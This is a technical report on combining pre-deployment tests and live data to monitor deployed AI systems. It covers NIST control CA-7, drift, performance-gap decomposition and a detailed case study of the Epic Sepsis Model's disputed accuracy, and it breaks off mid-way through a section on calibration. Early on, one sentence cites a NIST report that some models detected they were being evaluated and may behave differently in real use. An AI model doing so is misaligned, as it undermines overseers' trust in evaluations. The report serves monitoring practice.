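# Combining test results and operational data in the continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems

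## What test results and live data show, and why they can disagree

Organisations that build or buy an AI system normally test it before anyone relies on it. For example, a hospital checks a diagnostic model against old patient records, and a software company tests a new chatbot on a few thousand prepared questions. After release, the system is used on real cases, and its performance can change because the cases change, someone updates the software, or a component breaks. A continuous monitoring programme is a standing plan for detecting such changes. It sets what the organisation measures on the deployed system, how often it does so, who analyses the results and how the organisation responds to them.

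Continuous monitoring draws on three kinds of evidence. Pre-deployment tests evaluate a system, or an update to it, before it reaches users. Repeated tests evaluate it again after release. Operational data come from real use and include inputs, outputs, logs, delays, user feedback and, later, the outcomes of the cases the system handled. The three often disagree. If a model scores 90% in the test and 82% in the field, for example, the people responsible have to work out whether the model has got worse and, if it hasn't, what else explains the 8-point gap.

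### The security control behind the practice

The practice has a well-documented model in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards for information systems, which it calls controls. Under control CA-7, "Continuous Monitoring", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, an organisation has to:

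1. choose the metrics to monitor on the system;
2. set how often to monitor, and how often to assess whether the controls work;
3. carry out those assessments on a continuing basis;
4. keep monitoring the chosen metrics;
5. perform "correlation and analysis of information generated by control assessments and monitoring";
6. respond to what the analysis turns up;
7. report the system's security and privacy status to named people at a set interval.

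The fifth step raises an earlier version of the problem in this field. In a control assessment, an assessor follows a written plan to establish whether a safeguard works as intended. The assessment is the counterpart of a test, while monitoring supplies the live data. CA-7 requires the organisation to analyse the two together but gives no method for doing so.

NIST's glossary defines *continuous monitoring* as "maintaining ongoing awareness to support organizational risk decisions". A note under its entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* explains that the monitoring need only be frequent enough to support those decisions. A quarterly check can qualify if no decision is needed sooner. An enhancement to CA-7 divides risk monitoring into checking whether protective measures still work, whether they are in place, and whether the system or its surroundings have changed.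 For an AI system, a record of changes lets an analyst match a week of poor results to an update.

CA-7 covers security and privacy, not accuracy. The same seven steps appear in the May 2026 catalogue version of FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, part of the rules for cloud services that US federal agencies use. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) listed CA-7 among the controls it proposed to adapt for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. According to the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the adapted controls were still in development in October 2026. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with that term in federal usage.) CA-7 gives AI teams a sensible order of work, but they have to get the statistics from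 elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a pre-deployment test, the tester knows the right answer to every case and controls the conditions. Two versions of a system can be given identical questions, and a bad result harms nobody. But test conditions differ from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) notes that controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real interactions, and that an AI system may answer the same input differently on different occasions. More troubling, it adds, some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

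If a test is repeated after release with the same questions and marking, and the score falls by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed. But a fixed test cannot detect changes in what users send. A test written in 2024 still measures only how well the system answers its original questions, even if users now ask different ones.

Unlike tests, logs can cover all the traffic and are available immediately, so they are good for detecting delays, errors and unfamiliar kinds of request. But they don't contain the correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Logs are also hard to assemble in a large service, because they are spread over many machines and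 components.

User feedback is a more direct measure of quality, but the people who give it aren't representative of all users. One participant in the NIST workshops remarked that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that the unhappy ones answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and that one in five of them writes in, compared with one in a hundred satisfied users. The company would receive about ten complaints and ten compliments, so opinion would seem evenly split even though 95% of users like the product. The level of feedback is therefore a poor guide to quality, but a sudden change in it can be informative if users' habits of complaining have stayed the same.

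Outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, are usually the best evidence. But they can take months to appear, and sometimes the system's own action prevents them from appearing. When a bank blocks a payment that its model flagged as fraud, the bank may never learn whether the flag was right.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how late outcomes can delay or prevent an alarm. The researchers simulated worsening conditions for a mental-health classifier in 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. They set an alarm to go off when precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) fell more than 5% below its starting level. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps. When they arrived a month late, it never went off, and the researchers thought a year's delay was the most realistic for mental health. The alarm's failure is partly due to the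 simulation covering only about 33 days, so a month's delay leaves almost no outcomes to check. However, statistical tests on the most predictive inputs, which don't need outcomes, also found no shift.

### Labels, drift and scores

A label is the correct answer or true outcome used to judge an output, such as a confirmed diagnosis in medicine. Free text seldom has one correct answer, so developers often use a grader, which is a model or fixed procedure that labels outputs as good or bad. A baseline is the earlier measurement used to judge later ones, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. For example, a live score of 87% is a decline from a test score of 90% but an improvement on last month's 85%.

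Changes in the cases a system faces can be described with two distributions, P(X) and P(Y|X), where X is an input and Y is its correct answer. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each correct answer given the input. Together they describe all the cases, because P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

Input drift is a change in P(X), such as when a spam filter begins to receive more mail in Spanish. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), such as when fraudsters adopt the wording of an ordinary parcel notice, so that a message that used to be harmless should now be labeled "fraud". "Data drift" usually means input drift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) defines "covariate shift" more strictly, as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same.

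Degradation, a fall in how well the system does its job for any reason, is different from both kinds of drift. Drift towards easier cases, for example, raises the score. Concept drift can also occur without any change in the inputs. Two months of mail could have identical wording but different amounts of fraud, and only labels would reveal the difference. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which frames the detection of concept drift as a formal statistical test, identifies the cost and slowness of labels as the obstacle. Teams therefore monitor the inputs instead, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) described in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers. Formal drift tests and control charts can establish that the inputs have changed, but not that the system is performing worse.

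Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, is the simplest score. But many systems produce a number, such as a risk of 0.7, and need other measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a model scores two patients with a disease at 0.9 and 0.6, and three patients without it at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The model scores the sick patient higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

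AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but worsens calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk will treat too few people if the scores have halved, and a programme that tracks only AUROC will not detect the problem.

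Averages also hide severe faults that affect few requests. If a fault cuts accuracy from 90% to 50% on 5% of requests, overall accuracy drops by only 2 points. Analysts therefore look separately at slices of the traffic, such as one hospital, one software version or one type of server.

### Four explanations for a gap

When a live score falls short of a test score, there are four broad explanations, and they call for different repairs.

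Chance is the easiest explanation to check. For a system with true accuracy p, a score on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and about 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. A system with a true accuracy of 90% will therefore usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 cases. Checking many slices of the data makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent slices and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding the subgroups most affected, in which a domain expert sets beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth reporting.

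Next, the cases may differ. Live traffic may contain a larger share of hard cases than the test set did, in which case an unchanged system scores lower. This is input drift, and analysts can correct for it by reweighting, as the example below does. Concept drift is also a difference in the cases if a "case" means an input together with its correct answer, because the correct answers have changed and the software has not. Neither reweighting the inputs nor restoring last month's version of the software will fix concept drift.

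The system itself may also have changed. Here, "system" means everything between the user and the answer, including the model, the instructions that developers attach to it, the data feeds and the servers. To check for a change, operators can rerun a fixed test and compare the date of any drop in scores with the record of changes. The test must use the same route as live requests, because testing the model alone will miss a fault in the software around it.

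Finally, the measurement methods may differ. A test might count an answer as right only if it matches a stored one, while the live programme uses a grader to judge whether the answer was helpful. A clinic may take its labels from billing codes one year and doctors' notes the next. To check for this, an analyst can re-mark a batch of stored outputs with the new procedure. Because the outputs are the same, any difference in their scores comes from the marking.

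### A worked example

A company tests a system on questions, 80% of them easy and 20% hard. In live traffic, 40% of the questions are hard.

| Kind of case | Share of test set | Share of live traffic | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The test score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. If the system performs as before on each kind of case, its live score should be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85%. The company labels 1,000 live cases and finds an accuracy of 82%. The change in the mix of cases explains 5 points of the 8-point drop, but not the other 3.

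The 3-point gap between the predicted 85% and the live 82% could be due to chance, because both figures are estimates. The standard error of 82% on 1,000 cases is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or about 1.2 points, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The predicted 85% has a margin of about 2.7 points if the test set held 1,000 cases, because only 200 of those were hard and the company's estimate of accuracy on hard cases rests on them. Combining the two margins (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 3.6 points for the difference, which is larger than the gap. An analyst who considered only the 2.4-point margin would wrongly treat the gap as evidence of a decline. Adding 800 hard cases to the test set would reduce the combined margin to about 2.8 points without requiring any more labels from live use.

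Breaking results down by slice can show how strong the evidence of a decline is. An overall accuracy of 82% could mean that accuracy fell from 70% to 62.5% on hard cases and held steady on easy ones, or that it fell from 95% to 90% on easy cases and held steady on hard ones. With these sample sizes, the drop on hard cases is just within its margin of error of about 8 points, so the 3-point remainder would be doubtful evidence of a decline. The drop on easy cases is well outside its margin of under 3 points, so the same remainder would then be good evidence.

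*Who experiences large model decay and why?* contains the general formula:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the loss, which in the example is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The subscript 0 stands for the test and 1 for live use, and Z is the expected loss for a given kind of input. The first bracket is the effect of the change in the mix of inputs, which raises the error rate from 10% to 15%. The last term is the effect of the change in performance on the same kinds of input, which raises it from 15% to 18%.

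Either term of this sum can account for almost all of a real performance gap. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives an example of each. A model that predicts hospital readmission was 70% accurate on general patients but 53% accurate on patients with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different characteristics. A model that predicts who has health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but 66% accurate in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same characteristics were not equally likely to be insured in both states. Income contributed most to this second gap, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. Both examples compare populations rather than dates, but the arithmetic is the same.

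The method assumes that "hard" means the same thing in the test and in live data. If the live hard cases are harder than the test's, some of the remaining 3 points are still due to the changed mix. The method also cannot account for kinds of input that the test never contained, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures both effects only over inputs common to the two settings. Reweighting also needs plenty of data. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), researchers used it to try to repair models that had lost performance in a new setting, and it recovered at most 15% of the loss. They concluded that a changed mix alone could not explain the drop. That is plausible because they were studying known cases of concept drift, but they also suspected that their samples were too small for the weighting to work, which weakens the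 inference.

The remainder may also reflect a cause that the company has not checked for. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* sets out a procedure for credit-scoring models, which lenders often judge by the KS statistic, a measure of how well the scores separate people who default from people who repay. The procedure tests first for a change in the composition of the borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever is left to "intrinsic model degradation". That attribution is reliable only if the other possible causes have been ruled out. For example, a bank that had changed its definition of default would also see a remainder, even if the model had not degraded. In the example, the company should re-mark old outputs and rerun its fixed test before it attributes the 3 points to the system. Its decision rules, fixed in advance, should specify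 how large a remainder triggers action.

### How far practice has come

Few organisations seem to have this machinery in place. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the result was six categories of monitoring:

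- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it meet laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Comparing test scores with live scores falls mostly under functionality, where participants' complaints were basic. They asked how to establish a baseline and wanted agreed thresholds for how far a measurement may deviate before someone reviews it. They lacked good labelled data from live use, had trouble detecting drift and telling when a model had gone stale, and found it laborious to follow performance over long periods. Rao and colleagues left open which metrics can carry over from testing to live use and which have to change. Participants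 chose to attend the workshops, so their testimony shows what practitioners struggle with but not how common each difficulty is.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues searched academic papers and "gray" literature, such as preprints and the websites of monitoring tools, and kept 94 sources on systems in real use. Of these, 78 presented a method or a tool. The review found only claims and no formal evaluation for 45 of the 78. Another 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live production. These counts are strongly affected by the 39 tool websites in the sample, since vendors' pages are an unlikely place to find careful experiments. A buyer will usually have no published evidence that a given monitor catches real faults in service, though this doesn't mean that the tools fail.

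Coverage is also uneven. Changes in inputs were among the properties that the 94 sources monitored most often, but only two sources monitored concept drift, the kind of drift that requires labels to detect. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps of an AI agent, the servers, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five, and eight covered four. If a fault in a data feed or server makes answers worse, a monitor confined to the model can detect the decline but will not identify the cause. The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 of the 94 sources, was tracing a problem to the component that caused it.

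## The Epic Sepsis Model: why hospitals measured a different accuracy from the vendor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids reduces deaths, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is still developing. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many US hospitals use, offers a model meant to give an early warning. Several hospitals measured a much lower accuracy for the first version than Epic had reported, even though its weights were fixed and it performed the same calculation in those hospitals as in Epic's own tests.

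### The model, its alerts and the Michigan study

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record, such as laboratory results and medications, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. At two public hospitals in Houston, a warning interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the record of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2022 it released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own records.

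Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan challenged Epic's figures for the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They analysed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. Of the hospitalisations it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

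Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration hypothetical and said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

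The argument about thresholds is weak, because six was within Epic's recommended range and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed at least as many sepsis cases. A better argument is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics. Even so, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each of these patients.

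### What counts as sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers use rules to find cases in hospital records. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh attributed the difference in accuracy to Epic's rules. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used federal surveillance criteria, together with diagnosis codes that counted only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

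Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, although clinicians sometimes miss it. He did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

A later study measured how much the definition matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024. They compared the same scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits with three definitions of sepsis:

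| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 across the three definitions of sepsis, although the model and patients were the same. It was highest under the definition that dated the onset latest, perhaps because the model then had more hours of data, though three definitions are too few to establish this. A higher AUROC did not make the alerts more reliable. With a balanced threshold for each definition, the PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1, which counts fewer than half as many cases.

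Singh's explanation also fits a result for version 1 that Dutta and colleagues cite. When researchers at another hospital defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, they measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

### Which patients the hospital treats

Accuracy also varies between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Version 1 of the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the AUROC for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where 4% to 5% did.

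Hospitals with a lot of sepsis tend to treat very ill people, and many of their patients without sepsis also have abnormal blood pressure or failing organs. This overlap, rather than the high rate of sepsis itself, lowers the AUROC, because it makes patients with sepsis harder to distinguish from those without. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern within a single hospital system. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC of version 2 was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

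The choice of patients can therefore raise or lower a published score. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so the gap between its AUROC of 0.63 and the 0.89 is partly due to the different patients and does not measure how much Epic improved the model.

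### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has hundreds of them. In patient-level scoring, an analyst reduces these to one number per patient, usually the highest score before sepsis or discharge. In prediction-level scoring, the analyst judges each score by whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as eight hours.

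The two methods can give very different results from the same outputs. Suppose a model scores four patients every eight hours, and a score of 25 or more triggers an alert:

| Patient | Successive scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 35, 45 | Sepsis within 8 hours of the last score |
| B | 40, 38, 28 | Sepsis within 8 hours of the last score |
| C | 5, 20 | Went home without sepsis |
| D | 10, 8 | Went home without sepsis |

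At the patient level, each patient's highest score counts: 45 and 40 for the patients with sepsis, and 20 and 10 for the others. Every patient with sepsis ranks above every patient without it, so the AUROC is 1. Both flagged patients had sepsis, so the PPV is 100%.

At the prediction level, sepsis followed within eight hours of only two scores, A's 45 and B's 28. The other eight scores count as negative. The 45 is higher than all eight negatives and the 28 is higher than four, so the model ranks 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.75. Six scores triggered alerts and two of those alerts were correct, so the PPV is 33%.

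Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using version 2 scores from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024 and an alert threshold of 25. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. At the prediction level, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

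Tuttle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to bias in patient-level scoring. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, a period that an analyst can identify only in hindsight. This excluded any earlier false alarms for those patients. Patients without sepsis also had little time to reach a high score, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Using the whole stay for patients without sepsis has the opposite effect, because those who stay longer than eight hours have more opportunities for a false alarm.

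Prediction-level scoring can be too harsh. In the example, it counts patient A's first alert as false, although A developed sepsis 16 to 24 hours later and a doctor might have welcomed the warning. The result depends heavily on the time allowed between the alert and sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, studied 7,183 visits with a version 1 alert at the Houston hospitals. The PPV was 7.6% if sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the stay. But about half of the alerts counted as correct in the second figure came after sepsis had begun.

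The way a hospital delivers alerts also affects the measured accuracy. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overwhelming staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

### When treatment affects the evidence

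Clinicians often act before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. They might order a blood culture, which checks for infection, or a lactate test, which can indicate that organs are short of oxygen. Version 1 calculated its score partly from such orders in the patient's record, including those for antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has reached the model's inputs. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data can make a model look accurate but may enter the record too late to help clinicians start treatment earlier.

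Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much version 1 depended on late information. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

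| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The accuracy in the first row is higher than any Epic claimed, but it includes scores from after sepsis had set in, which are useless as a warning. The last row is the fairest test of whether the model can detect sepsis that clinicians don't already suspect, and there it did no better than chance.

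Leakage may not fully explain the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information of any kind earlier in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the time of the first relevant order and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, so much of the Epic model's 0.15 fall probably reflects the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest its reliance on clinicians. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Orders are also an imperfect sign that doctors suspected sepsis, since they give fluids and antibiotics for many other reasons.

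Treatment can also change the outcome that analysts use as the label. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If the alerts lead to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis in 10 of those 20, the records will show only 10 cases, and the measured PPV will be 10% instead of 20%.

Alerts can also distort the labels in the model's favour. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a borderline patient, the patient can then be recorded as having sepsis and the alert counted as correct. Hospital records alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

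Hospitals can remove the influence of the alerts by running the model silently, so that no clinician sees its scores. The Boston-area and Mass General Brigham studies both did this. Silent running does not remove the effect of treatment that clinicians start on their own initiative, so analysts still need to separate scores calculated before the first relevant order from those calculated after it.

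### Version 2 and the 2026 evidence

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems that had each retrained the model on their own records. The patient-level AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The researchers also tested version 1 on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, which makes the comparison sounder than one between studies. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than version 2's at every site.

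Version 2 also did better at predicting sepsis before clinicians acted. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that performance did not fall significantly before treatment. However, in their data, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. A second measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose at the same time, so the restriction may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

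False alarms remain a serious problem. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the patient-level PPV at the four health systems was between 13% and 26%. When the researchers scored each prediction and looked for sepsis within the next 12 hours, the PPV was only 3% to 5%, so staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

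The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the model's sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The alerts were live during this study, so they may have influenced the labels. The researchers give two reasons to think the effect was small: the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, and version 2 replaced version 1 without any other change to how staff worked. This makes it less likely that version 2 introduced a new distortion, but it doesn't rule out a distortion common to both versions, because version 1 was already sending alerts.

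For version 2, the hospitals' figures broadly agree with Epic's. Epic told the researchers it had measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Retraining on local records may explain some of the agreement, but not all of it, because Tuttle and colleagues obtained a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 without retraining. Epic and the hospitals now also use versions of the same definition, Sepsis-3, and the published comparisons rely on patient-level scores.

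Prediction-level results still vary widely. With a four-hour limit, Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, well above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found in the Boston area. The figures are not directly comparable, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Their method excludes the part of the AUROC that arises because sepsis is more common in the first hours of a stay, when scores also tend to be high.

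The meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues pools external studies of several Epic models published up to August 2025. For version 1 of the sepsis model, it combines three studies covering 11 sites and gives an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval lies below Epic's range. The evidence is narrower than the number of sites suggests, because nine of the sites come from one study and the other two studies cover overlapping periods in Michigan. Results also varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy at any one of them.

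Epic's index for predicting a patient's deterioration nearly matched the company's own test results, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80. Its model for identifying patients who may need end-of-life care fell further short, scoring 0.76 compared with Epic's 0.89.

### What a local validation has to settle

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model on their own patients before clinicians see its alerts, to budget for continued monitoring, and to consider retraining the model locally. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to retrain version 2. A hospital also has to choose its own threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases with version 2 required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many cases that a lower one would catch.

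The right unit of analysis depends on how the hospital plans to use the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital needs to know how many listed patients will develop sepsis at some point. Counted this way, staff at the four health systems would have had to evaluate four to eight alerts for each true one. If each high score interrupts a nurse, the prediction-level figure of 21 to 35 alerts is a better guide to the workload. In either case, the validation should record when clinicians first acted, and the hospital should repeat it because performance can change over time even within one hospital.

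Even a good result would not show that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked Epic's sepsis model to better outcomes. It reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more aware of sepsis may record more of the mild cases. The death rate among recorded cases would then fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

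## Four hospital AI systems followed into routine use

Studies of the Epic Sepsis Model mostly compared hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems inside one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models during that time. All four had met the organisation's standards in pre-deployment tests but performed worse in use.

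Kopanitsa concluded that calibration worsened before AUROC did, that missing and late inputs allowed earlier warning than outcome labels, and that changes in hospital workflow contributed more to the decline than changes in the patients did. The published figures support some of these conclusions better than others.

### What Kopanitsa recorded

| System | What it predicts | Predictions | Patients | Usual wait for the label |
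|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 105,000 | 1–3 days |
| B | Sepsis | 410,000 | 26,000 | 3–14 days |
| C | A diagnosis, in outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 74,000 | 2–8 weeks |
| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR scans | 68,000 | 55,000 | 7–30 days |

The study divides each system's history into three phases: validation before release, the first six months of use, and all later use. Kopanitsa excluded systems that ran silently and any whose operators retrained the model or changed its threshold or purpose. This rules out deliberate changes to the model as a cause of the decline. The results therefore cover only unchanged models, and a hospital that updates its models regularly might see less decline.

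For each month, Kopanitsa calculated AUROC and calibration, along with the share of expected inputs that were missing when the model ran, how late the data arrived and which kinds of input were available. The data link each prediction to the inputs the model had at that moment and to the patient's later outcome. The link to the inputs is necessary because hospital records change after the model runs. If a model runs at 14:00 and a blood result arrives at 14:20, an analyst who opens the record a month later will find the result there and may assume that the model used it.

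Linking also lets analysts wait the right length of time for each label. If a patient scored by system D dies on day 3, the label can be recorded that day, but nobody can confirm a good outcome until day 30. An analyst who calculated calibration after ten days, using only the labels available by then, would include only patients who had the event.

### Calibration slope and intercept

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, and 12 of them have the event. If the model overstates everyone's risk by the same rule, a correction could turn every 20% into 12%, every 5% into 2.8% and every 50% into 35%. The patients would still be ranked in the same order of risk, so the AUROC would not change.

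The calibration intercept measures this kind of general error. Analysts convert each predicted risk p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and find the constant they must add to the log-odds for the predictions to match the outcomes. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 12% are −1.99, so the intercept in the example is about −0.6. The target is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high on average.

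The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out. It is the multiplier b in this equation:

log-odds of the event = a + b × predicted log-odds

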